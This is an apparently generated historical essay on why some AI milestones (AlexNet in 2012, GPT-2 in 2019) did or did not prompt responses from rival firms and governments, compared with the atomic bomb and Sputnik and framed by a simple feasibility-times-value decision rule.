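# AI milestones that failed to provoke rival governments or firms

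## How a demonstration informs rivals and how it moves them to act

An AI milestone is a publicly reported result that demonstrates a new AI capability or method. Rival companies and governments can usually read about it within days. Some milestones have led rivals to start large programmes, but most rivals responded without urgency to others, including a few that researchers now count among the most important of the past fifteen years. Explaining the difference requires knowing what a rival learns from a result and why it would act on it. Most of the ideas on both points come from histories of the atomic bomb and the first satellites.

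Nearly all the AI systems concerned are neural networks. A neural network is a program of many simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the connections a little each time so that its output improves. The adjustable strengths are called parameters. GPT-3, a text-predicting model that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. Computing power, or compute, here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, based on a figure in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern.

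### Wiener's one secret

In his early-1950s book *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the only secret the makers of the atomic bomb might have kept was that a bomb was possible. Once the United States had used one, every potential enemy knew it could be built.

Wiener reached this view through code-breaking. He thought the most valuable thing a codebreaker can know is that a message means something, which is why people who want to waste a codebreaker's time mix meaningless strings in with the real traffic. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem in physics has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener argued that once the world's scientists are assured that a problem "of this importance" is soluble, somebody will solve it independently in a few years, and this could happen anywhere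 in the world because many countries have talent and laboratories.

Wiener's war work gave his view some support. An integral equation he had helped to solve came up in three unrelated military projects, but secrecy kept the groups apart, and getting the result to all of them took the equivalent of three separate discoveries. He told the story to complain about secrecy, which he estimated had caused a delay of six months to a year. It is also an example of capable people reaching the same result separately once they need it.

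Wiener leaves that last condition out of his argument. His conclusion holds only for a country that wants the bomb badly enough to pay for it. In the next paragraph he credits the Nazi threat, and the sense of emergency it created, with bringing Bohr, Fermi, Szilard and the others into one project, and he doubts that propaganda could hold such a group together through years of rearmament. But he never applies this point about motivation to his argument about secrets. For the bomb he hardly needed to, because its first use showed at once that the weapon worked and how valuable it was to have one. Hiroshima is the standard example of a demonstration that led to a crash programme (a large, urgent effort that takes priority over other spending to match or overtake a rival). The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, but as Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, no other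 state could then have mustered both the motivation and the resources.

The years before 1945 are a better test of whether knowledge leads to action without urgency. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists major political commitment as a requirement separate from the basic physics and the development work. Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938. By the end of April 1939, a team in France had published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible, and the *New York Times* had written about large fission explosions. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery, calls the prospect of a bomb "common knowledge". Nevertheless, a badly run committee with few resources oversaw the American programme for three years. The government then committed itself, spending $1.8 billion in the last three years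 of the effort, compared with $15 million in the previous three, by Ord's figures.

Part of the American delay came from ignorance rather than lack of will. British physicists had worked out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the Americans had missed for two years, and Britain had sent over its findings in the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who headed the American programme, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British side, had to fly to the United States and tell the physicist Ernest Lawrence about it in person.

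### What a rival can learn and what it can miss

A demonstration can show rivals that something is possible, roughly how to do it, and what it costs, which is its informational effect. It can also change how willing they are to spend money and effort on matching it, which is its motivational effect.

The question of value connects what rivals learn from a demonstration with whether they act on it. Rivals can fairly easily learn feasibility, method and cost from a published result. Value is harder, because each rival has to judge what the thing would be worth in its own hands, and it can be right about the first three and still get the value wrong. American officials made this mistake with satellites in the 1940s, as NASA's *Vanguard*, a history of the first public US satellite project, describes in detail.

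In October 1945 a Navy committee recommended building a research satellite of about 2,000 pounds and launching it on a rocket that burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Engineers at the California Institute of Technology confirmed the committee's calculations. In May 1946 Project RAND, then a unit of the Douglas Aircraft Company, told the Army Air Forces that existing technology was sufficient and that a satellite could be in orbit by mid-1951. The Navy estimated that going beyond preliminary work would cost well over $5 million. Although officials now had a method, a cost estimate and evidence that a satellite was feasible, a panel of civilian scientists advising the Defense Department rejected the idea in March 1948 because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had shown a use "commensurate with the presently expected cost".

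Feasibility was less settled in those years than this suggests. Vannevar Bush, the most influential American scientist of the day, doubted that engineers could soon build even an intercontinental missile, and the Naval Research Laboratory had looked into a satellite early in 1946 and reluctantly concluded that the engineering was not ready. Still, the panel's stated reason concerned usefulness, and people had told the government what a satellite would be good for. Louis Ridenour of Project RAND argued that a rocket able to launch one would be most of the way to an intercontinental missile, since the missile needs an initial velocity of 4.4 miles per second and the satellite 5.4. In its 1946 study, RAND asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another country got there first. Another RAND paper, in 1951, discussed the satellite as an instrument of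 political strategy. According to NASA, most of the officials who read it saw the point only in October 1957, after years in which the written argument for a satellite's value had not moved them.

### A simple rule, with numbers

A piece of arithmetic helps to keep these things apart. It is an illustration, and there is no reason to think that any government or company has ever sat down and computed it. Suppose that a rival who is paying attention acts if

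p × s × V > C

where p is the rival's belief that the thing is feasible, s is its chance of catching up if it tries, V is the value it puts on having the thing, and C is the cost of the attempt. News about feasibility raises p. News about method mostly raises s, and may lower C as well. The motivational effect works through V.

In one hypothetical case, a firm thinks a new technique has a one-in-five chance of working, and then a competitor shows that it works. In another, a state is already nearly sure that a device is possible when it sees an enemy deploy one.

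| | p | s | V | p × s × V | C | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, before | 0.20 | 0.5 | $80m | $8m | $50m | No |
| Firm, after | 0.95 | 0.5 | $80m | $38m | $50m | No |
| State, before | 0.90 | 0.6 | $600m | $324m | $500m | No |
| State, after | 0.95 | 0.6 | $3,000m | $1,710m | $500m | Yes |

The firm's belief in feasibility has almost quintupled, and it values the technique at more than the attempt would cost, but it still does not try. It would have to value the technique at about $105 million before trying made sense. The state has learned almost nothing about feasibility, and it acts because V rose fivefold. At its old valuation, the new p would have brought the left-hand side only to $342 million, which is less than the cost.

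V is the difference between having the thing and going without, so it includes the harm of being seen to lose, and it can jump even when the device is no more useful than it was the day before. C has to include whatever else the same people could be doing. While the satellite proposals stalled, the Naval Research Laboratory's rocket section lost about twenty of its best people to a crash programme in nuclear weapons. The term s can fall if a demonstration puts the leader so far in front that a rival decides it can't catch up, so a more impressive milestone may draw a weaker response. This possibility is studied in formal models of races.

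The condition about paying attention matters too. Briggs's committee had the MAUD report, but a report in a file changes nobody's p.

### Sputnik as the yardstick

The real event that most resembles the invented state is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957. By then hardly anybody in a position to act doubted that a satellite was possible. The White House had announced in July 1955 that the United States would launch one for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of international research. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* says it was well known that both countries were working on satellites, but many Americans had never imagined that the Soviet Union would get there first. The method was also available. Time's *Project Vanguard*, published just after the launch, reported that the administration could have speeded up Vanguard, its official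 satellite project, or started a crash programme using the Army's Jupiter rocket, but had done neither. Army missile men boasted that they could reach orbit with Jupiter on a month's notice.

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October taught Americans something about Soviet rockets. The Soviets claimed that Sputnik weighed more than eight times as much as the 20-odd-pound satellite planned for Vanguard, and a rocket that can lift such a load into orbit can also carry a warhead a very long way. President Eisenhower maintained that the launch had changed nothing about the country's security, but Congress and the newspapers disagreed. The value of an American space programme rose partly because of what the launch implied about Soviet missiles and partly because Americans felt humiliated, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out how much each contributed.

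The United States responded quickly to Sputnik. According to Defense Media Network's *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure*, the Soviets launched a second Sputnik with a dog aboard a month after the first, the Army put Explorer 1 in orbit about the end of January 1958, and a Defense Department directive created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) on 7 February, five months ahead of the civilian space agency NASA. ARPA started with an appropriation of $520 million. On 2 September Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, which authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. Funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, tripled within a year, according to Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, which contrasts this record with the much cooler American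 reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A "Sputnik moment" has come to mean any visible success by a rival that shocks a country or company into a large response. In 2020 Gwern quoted Wiener's passage about the one secret and asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as such a moment. He paired the passage with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, that neural networks had needed data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would work.

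Sutskever's conviction is a high p held before the proof arrives, and it points to a difficulty that Wiener did not face. Other states wanted the same bomb that the United States had shown to be possible. GPT-3 proved only that a system like itself was possible, so if a rival wanted a far more capable successor, p for that successor was still a matter of conviction. A rival that stayed put may have doubted the next step or seen little value in it, and the two look the same from outside.

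### Telling a response from a coincidence

A response here means a dated, checkable act by a rival, such as a budget, a programme, a reorganisation or a training run, that someone can trace to the milestone. Sputnik is a good case for trying out the tests because even this textbook example does not clearly pass them all.

Vanguard cannot be a response to Sputnik, since the government announced it more than two years earlier. Sputnik did prompt the decision to launch Explorer 1, but the ability to launch it already existed. Explorer 1 went up less than four months after Sputnik, which is too little time to design and build an orbital rocket. The engine of Explorer 1's launcher came out of an Air Force missile contract, and the contractor had drawn on design work for a research rocket that the Navy had felt obliged to drop after 1948.

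Another test is whether the people who took the step cite the milestone as their reason. Such a citation is necessary evidence, but it is easy to produce. The National Archives page *Act of September 2, 1958* presents the education act as a result of Sputnik. But the act's House sponsor, Carl Elliott, was already holding hearings on education legislation when Sputnik launched. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, his aide Mary Jolley remembers him telephoning to say that this was "our chance to do something". According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested promoting the bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and the sponsors renamed it to match. Sputnik seems to have got the bill through Congress without having inspired it.

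The size of a rival's response should be judged against what it was already spending. Some of ARPA's early space money was existing funds under a new heading. But annual research spending by the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to over $13 billion in 1964, compared with about $6 billion if the linear trend of the late 1950s had continued. Not all of that increase can be attributed to Sputnik in 1957, because by 1964 the United States had also decided to go to the Moon.

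A milestone will seem more influential than it was if the rival government was already worried. The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile on 27 August 1957, less than six weeks before Sputnik, and several advisory committees had been warning Eisenhower about Soviet weapons technology for years. The best check is to look at what the rival was doing in the months before the milestone, and whether it then changed its plans or only sped them up.

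Secret responses are the hardest to rule out. While Vanguard progressed slowly in public, the United States also had a secret spy satellite programme, and Eisenhower had quietly accelerated work on missiles. Public announcements showed much less than Washington was doing. The problem is worse with companies, which can train a large model without telling anyone and may never release it. In 2020, Gwern wondered whether Google was already developing an equivalent of GPT-4 internally, and outsiders could not check. A finding that nobody responded therefore means only that no response has come to light, and it becomes more reliable as years pass and former employees talk without revealing one.

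## AlexNet, 2012: how companies and governments responded

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their professor, Geoffrey Hinton. In the autumn of 2012 it won an annual image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised other scientists, and some of the world's richest companies were soon bidding to hire all three. Companies can often hide how they react to a competitor's result, but this bidding left documents that reporters later drew on.

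### The contest and the network

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues gathered the images from the web and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label them. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images and then had to label 150,000 new ones. The usual score is the top-5 error rate, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

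In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers, about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. Such a network passes small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it appears. After training, the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer responded to patterns such as edges at various angles and blobs of colour. Later layers combine these responses, and the last one gives a probability for each of the 1,000 labels. The team chose the layout of the layers, but the network learned all the patterns from the labelled photographs.

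Units in earlier networks usually squashed their output into a narrow range, which slows learning. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. In a test on a smaller set of images, a network with such units reached the same training error six times as fast as one with the older kind. Each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split AlexNet across two. To keep it from memorising its training images, they added shifted and mirrored copies, and switched off a random half of the units in two layers at every training step.

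*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reprinted in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017, reports that training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. These consumer graphics cards sold for about $500 each at launch, so the pair cost about $1,000, excluding the rest of the computer. Running one image through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations, and training on it takes roughly three times as many. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, for a total of about 5 × 10^17 operations. Training GPT-3 eight years later took more than half a million times as many.

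The winning entry took more computing than this, because the team averaged the predictions of seven networks.

| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them trained first on all of ImageNet (the winning entry) | 15.3% |
| Best entry from any other team | 26.2% |

Even a single network, trained in under a week on $1,000 worth of graphics cards, would have won the 2012 contest by eight percentage points. Earlier progress had been slow. On the images from the 2010 contest, that year's winner had an error rate of 28.2%, the best result published before AlexNet was 25.7%, and AlexNet's was 17.0%.

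### What a rival could have inferred

Before the contest, most vision researchers thought that a program could never learn to classify natural photographs just from labeled examples. They believed people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint, the AlexNet team recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher at New York University, because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". AlexNet made learning from examples seem much more feasible to people who held this view.

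A well-informed rival who read the paper in December 2012 would have learned both the method and its cost. The paper gave the size of every layer and the training settings, and Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton put their graphics-card code online. Most of the techniques were old. Several groups had worked out how to train networks with more than one layer in the 1980s, and Dan Cireşan and colleagues had described a somewhat similar design in 2011. Earlier networks had lacked labelled images and computing power, but by 2012 a university group could get enough of both. AlexNet therefore exposed an overhang, a gap between what people could build with existing hardware and budgets and what anyone had tried to build.

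"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, said that the network's size depended mainly on the memory of the graphics cards (GPUs) and on how long the researchers were willing to wait. It added that the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This is close to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks grow steadily more capable when given more computing power, data and size. Gwern describes the hypothesis as an old idea that only a few pioneers held.

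A rival could reasonably have doubted how far the method would go. On a harder version of ImageNet with more than 10,000 categories, the network's first guess was wrong for 67.4% of the images. That beat the best published alternative, at 78.1%, but was still far from a usable product. The method also depended on more than a million labelled examples, and few other tasks had that many. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" said that training on unlabelled data would probably help, but did not test it. The contest did not show whether the method would work on language.

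The value of AlexNet's result was uncertain and depended on who might use it. A search company with a huge number of pictures to index had an obvious use for a program that could label them. But AlexNet still mislabelled about 15 in every 100 photographs when allowed five guesses at each, so a defence ministry could easily have seen it as ordinary academic progress.

### The auction

The first offer came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, trace it to Yu Kai, an AI researcher who had met Hinton at a conference and recently joined Baidu. He noticed the paper, and Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it in Beijing. Hinton turned the offer down, but it made him wonder how much other companies might pay. "We did not know how much we were worth," he said later. After talking to lawyers and acquisition experts,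 he decided to hold an auction for the group, which had formed a company called DNNresearch.

Four companies took part in the auction: Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a London start-up that had raised its first funding, about $2.25 million, only two years earlier. DeepMind soon dropped out. According to documents that Metz and colleagues cite, the others raised the price to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton and his students stopped the auction because they wanted to work for Google. The bids were still rising, so at least one of the companies would have paid more.

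Google's purchase became public in March 2013, according to Marginally Interesting (2014), a blog by the researcher Mikio Braun. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had won Hinton over by asking whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Google had evidently understood that model size mattered.

Google already believed in neural networks before the contest. Earlier in 2012, its researchers had trained a large network that learned to pick out cats in YouTube videos. Jeff Dean, the senior Google engineer who supervised Hinton's stint as a "64-year-old intern", had written his 1990 undergraduate thesis on spreading neural network computations across many processors (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). AlexNet gave such people a strong reason to hire Hinton's group before Baidu or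 Microsoft did, but it probably did little to persuade them that neural networks could work.

### Purchases and hiring after the auction

The auction also helped bring about a much larger deal. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, had always told his staff that the company would stay independent. Metz and colleagues report that he changed his mind once he saw what large companies would pay for researchers, and that by the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind. Google offered $650 million. Facebook offered the founders more for themselves but would not accept their demands for a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee the technology. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014.

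AlexNet contributed indirectly to Google's purchase of DeepMind. It led to the auction, which made DeepMind willing to sell. Google wanted to buy because its chief executive, Larry Page, had seen a demonstration of DeepMind's software learning to play Atari video games. Even without AlexNet, a large company might well have bought DeepMind, though perhaps later or on different terms.

The evidence linking other responses to AlexNet varies a lot. Baidu opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, soon after trying to buy AlexNet's makers, so the connection is hard to doubt. Facebook announced in December 2013 that LeCun would head its new research centre. He had worked on convolutional networks for more than twenty years, so AlexNet's success must have made him a more attractive hire, but this is an inference, not something Facebook stated. Marginally Interesting lists a new Amazon laboratory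 in the same wave, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, headed by Ralf Herbrich, who had come from Microsoft and Facebook. The laboratory was recruiting senior machine learning researchers in general, so it may have had nothing to do with AlexNet.

The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) reports an estimate by Quid, a data firm, that technology giants including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015 as they raced to expand in AI, four times as much as in 2010. This increase doesn't show whether AlexNet prompted the spending either, because the comparison starts two years before AlexNet and part of the growth could have happened without it. The estimate implies about $2.1 billion of deals in 2010, so the $44 million paid for DNNresearch would have been about 2% of even that year's spending.

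Companies clearly responded to AlexNet. If Metz and colleagues have the order of events right, Baidu's offer, the auction and the first approaches to DeepMind all happened before the end of 2012, within a few months of the contest. Vision researchers responded more slowly, but still quickly by academic standards. In the epilogue to the reprint, the AlexNet team write that the field switched to deep networks "over the next year or two", and that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu came to use them widely. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three.

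The companies bought a small firm, then a larger one, and hired some professors. None of this amounted to a crash programme, and no company is known to have put AI ahead of its main business because of AlexNet.

### What governments did

Much less is known about governments. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) finds that the Chinese government had supported AI earlier, but made it an explicit national priority and funded it substantially only in the few years before he wrote. The earliest initiative he connects with this change is "Internet Plus", a 2015 digital economy policy, and the plan that added AI to it by name covers 2016 to 2018. Two professors who advised on the 2017 national AI plan credited a different milestone, the Go-playing program AlphaGo's 2016 victory, with making officials reconsider. So a Chinese company was bidding more than $40 million for AlexNet's makers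 about three years before the central government had a plan with AI in its title.

The White House published reports on AI in October 2016, four years after the contest and seven months after AlphaGo's victory, so AlexNet is unlikely to have been their only cause. The reports also followed several years of corporate investment, which could have caught officials' attention even without either milestone.

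It is unclear whether any agency in the United States, the European Union, Japan or South Korea moved money between 2012 and 2015 because of AlexNet. Observers would probably have noticed a public crash programme on the scale of the American reaction to Sputnik, but they could easily have missed a modest shift in research grants, since a grant for neural network research need not mention rivalry.

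### Why there was no public alarm

News of the broader advance in deep learning travelled quickly, although perhaps only specialists could understand AlexNet's result. A fall in top-5 error from 26% to 15% means little to a minister, and few people outside computer vision had heard of ImageNet. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, quoted LeCun as saying that the jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". The *New York Times* ran the article on its front page, as IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) records. IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, had held a summer school on deep learning that year, with LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng of Stanford as organisers. Six days after the article, Steed (2012), in *Recent Developments in Deep Learning*, shared the news on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium,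 an American research-planning body.

Public coverage, however, left out much of what made AlexNet important. Slashdot's *A.I. Advances Through Deep Learning* quotes a passage from Markoff's article that illustrates the work of Hinton's students with their win in a different contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck to find useful molecules. Steed's examples were Apple's voice assistant Siri and machines that drive cars or work in factories. Readers could learn from this coverage that AI was advancing, but not that two graduate students had beaten the whole field using $1,000 worth of graphics cards, or that they expected bigger networks to do better still.

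Baidu learned these things because Yu understood the paper and his employer could afford to act on it. He played much the same part as Mark Oliphant had with the British findings on the atomic bomb. A government would have needed someone similar who had access to an official with a budget. Some governments may have had such a person, so the difficulty of understanding the result explains only part of their apparent lack of response.

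A better explanation is that the first uses were commercial. Google, Facebook and Baidu could put better image recognition into products they already ran, and even a small improvement was worth a lot because they had so many users. The military and intelligence value was real but less immediate. Governments and companies could have read the paper and been equally sure of feasibility (p), yet still have differed widely on value (V).

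There was also no rival state to fear. AlexNet came from a Canadian university, and an American company hired its makers. The only fact that might have worried Washington was that a Chinese company had bid almost as much as Google, but the bidding was private. Either this explanation or the commercial one could account for governments' calm, and AlexNet alone isn't enough to tell them apart. That would require a commercial milestone from a rival state or a military one from a friendly country.

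Publishing the method openly also lowered the pressure on companies and governments to respond. Unlike Sputnik, which took a rocket to match, AlexNet required only two graphics cards, some public code and a person who knew how to use them. Universities could therefore catch up without emergency government funding.

The method was public, but the expertise to use it was still expensive. The graphics cards cost about $1,000, while hiring three people who could make such a network work cost $44 million. Anyone content to follow could use the published method without a crash programme. Google and Baidu wanted to lead, so they were ready to pay heavily for a head start rather than wait for others to learn the skill.

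## GPT-2, 2019: a model withheld as dangerous

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. The decision brought GPT-2 far more public attention than AlexNet had received, much of it focused on the danger of fake text.

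### What GPT-2 could do

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To avoid junk, they took only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It differed from OpenAI's previous model, GPT, mainly in having more than ten times the parameters and training text.

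Most language programs of the time learned a single task from thousands of labelled examples, but GPT-2 was trained without any. Its makers reasoned that web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks, as when an English article quotes a French sentence and then translates it, so a network that became good enough at predicting such pages would have to learn some translation. To get a summary, the researchers gave GPT-2 a news article followed by "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read), which web users often type before a summary, and let it continue the text.

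GPT-2's results were uneven. It beat the best published scores on seven of eight word-prediction tests without training on data made for those tests. On questions about a passage, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. But its summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30 to 50%. Its translations from French were poor, though the team had not expected it to translate at all, because they had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English. Radford and colleagues called its performance on tasks it had not been trained for "still far from use-able" in practice.

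The team trained four versions of different sizes. The table shows their accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The previous record was 59.2%, and people score above 95%. The table also shows how credible readers found news stories written by the three larger versions.

| Parameters | Public release | LAMBADA accuracy | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | February 2019 | 46.0% | not given |
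| 345 million | May 2019 | 55.5% | 6.07 |
| 762 million | August 2019 | 60.1% | 6.72 |
| 1,542 million | November 2019 | 63.2% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI later gave the three smaller sizes as 124, 355 and 774 million.)

For a rival, the most important finding in the paper was that larger versions of the model performed better. Between the two smallest versions, accuracy on LAMBADA rose by about six percentage points for each doubling in size, and between the two largest by about three. Some slowing is normal as scores climb, but a sceptic could have taken it as a sign that increasing size would soon stop helping. But Radford and colleagues found that even the largest version had not learned all it could from its training text. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), predicted further gains from more computing power and data. Any rival who read either document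 would have seen the scaling hypothesis, supported by four data points.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI said it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It withheld the larger models, the training code, and the data. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work without its help, but it wanted to limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

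In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published successively larger versions of GPT-2, studied the effects of each, and shared the unreleased versions with selected research partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners had learned by November.

Researchers at Cornell University showed readers news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's August update. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist material, and found that it produced consistent propaganda for each.

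OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's output about 95% of the time, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Small error rates matter because online platforms handle so many messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine posts would flag 10,000 in every million.

Actual misuse was hard to find. OpenAI watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and saw some talk of using GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning. The talk died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning had helped to prompt it. They cautioned that well-funded groups, especially those working for states, were much harder to observe.

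Readers found the 1.5-billion-parameter model's text only slightly more credible than the previous model's, which made OpenAI more willing to release the model. Other developers had already published larger ones by then.

### Caution or publicity

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, described the reaction the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He wrote that language researchers were largely negative, complaining that GPT-2 was nothing special and didn't deserve press coverage, and that OpenAI was holding it back to generate hype. But every layperson he had spoken to had reacted with "stunned amazement".

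OpenAI's concern was very good publicity, and the charge that the company was seeking it has some merit. The announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and a company that expects others to copy its model can't hope to contain the danger for long. But the concern also looks genuine. OpenAI had written in its charter almost a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Howard also pointed out that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed earlier report on such risks, had a lead author who now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision.

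The complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special matters more for the question of rivals. Howard agreed that it contained no new algorithm and was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before. That made it a minor paper by academic standards, but to anyone who accepted the scaling hypothesis, the important result was that an old design improved simply by growing. The people best able to copy GPT-2 were therefore often the least inclined to think it worthwhile. Howard thought they had missed something Wiener would have recognised, which is that the hard part in the history of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all.

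Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built Grover, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news, and released it in stages. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, chose not to publish some of its models. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced a text generator but released only a version about the size of the GPT-2 model that was already public.

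### Students rebuild it

Howard guessed that renting enough graphics cards to train GPT-2 in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months, and both guesses held up well.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to go public with a replication attempt. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, he reports spending about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had never used a transformer before. He trained a full-size model in about a week and planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he withheld it. His post links to sample texts but gives no test scores, so it shows that a student could train a network of GPT-2's size but not whether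 the result was as good.

The second attempt to recreate GPT-2 came with better evidence. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling adapted Grover's code and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $50,000 in cloud computing. On most test datasets it predicted text about as well as the original. They released it in August, nearly three months before OpenAI released its own. The students told Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* that they wanted to show that such work didn't require an elite laboratory. Their reconstruction of OpenAI's dataset stayed in use longer than the model. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset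 created by Brown graduate students*.

GPT-2 caused both replications. The students copied its design, and the Brown team said they built a large model because OpenAI refused to release its largest one. If OpenAI had published everything in February, there would have been little point in replicating it. But neither group was trying to overtake OpenAI. The Brown team argued that defenders needed a large model to counter fake text, and that so many people could build one that withholding theirs would protect nobody.

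Google lent both projects computing power for free through a program for outside researchers. Leahy said the machine he used was more powerful than OpenAI's. These loans show that Google had suitable hardware to spare, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain what its own laboratories did or didn't do about GPT-2. The loans are not evidence that Google was responding to GPT-2.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 in private. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five of them, but it did not name them and said such conversations were difficult because they touched on proprietary systems. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in November that they had mostly failed to find out how replication efforts elsewhere were going. Since even OpenAI could not count the replications, a history based on public announcements will certainly miss some.

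### Larger models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft

Other companies soon trained larger models of the same kind as GPT-2. By August 2019 Nvidia, which makes the chips used for most AI training, had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Google followed in October with T5, which had 11 billion, and Microsoft in February 2020 with Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion.

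Nvidia is the clearest case of a firm building on OpenAI's design, because OpenAI described Nvidia's new system as an 8.3-billion-parameter GPT-2. But Nvidia had its own reason to build an enormous model, since it sells chips and a model that needs hundreds of them is good advertising. GPT-2 probably determined which model Nvidia enlarged, but without it Nvidia might well have enlarged another.

The case is weaker for Google, which was already developing language models. Its researchers had published BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, in October 2018, four months before GPT-2. The largest BERT was about the size of GPT-2's second-smallest version. T5 continued Google's existing work on models that first learn from general text and then train on particular tasks, a second step that GPT-2 tried to do without. GPT-2 may still have encouraged Google to build larger models.

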